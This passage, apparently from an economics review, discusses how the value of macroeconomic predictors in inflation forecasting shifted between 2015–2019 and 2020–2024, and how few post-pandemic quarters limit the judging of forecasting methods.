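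The value of macroeconomic predictors also changed over time. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares inflation forecasts that use them with forecasts from past inflation alone, up to 24 months ahead. From 2015 to 2019, the macroeconomic predictors raised the average absolute error by 13% to 19%, depending on the range of horizons. From 2020 to 2024, they made almost no difference at the shortest horizons and lowered the error by 27% at the longest. Twelve months ahead, both forecasts missed the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, and the one based on past inflation remained about 10% more accurate. A lasso penalty tuned on data from 2015 to 2019 could therefore have excluded predictors that later improved forecasts at the longest horizons.

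Forecasters also have few post-pandemic observations for judging methods. *LGB+* (2026), which compares standard econometric models with machine-learning ones, scores the two periods separately. For GDP, unemployment and industrial production, its second period starts in the first quarter of 2022, because the extreme swings just after the lockdowns would have distorted the scores. It ends in the first quarter of 2025, which leaves 13 quarters. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard error of the ratio of two RMSFEs is then about 9%, several times the typical gain from selecting factors in the earlier studies.
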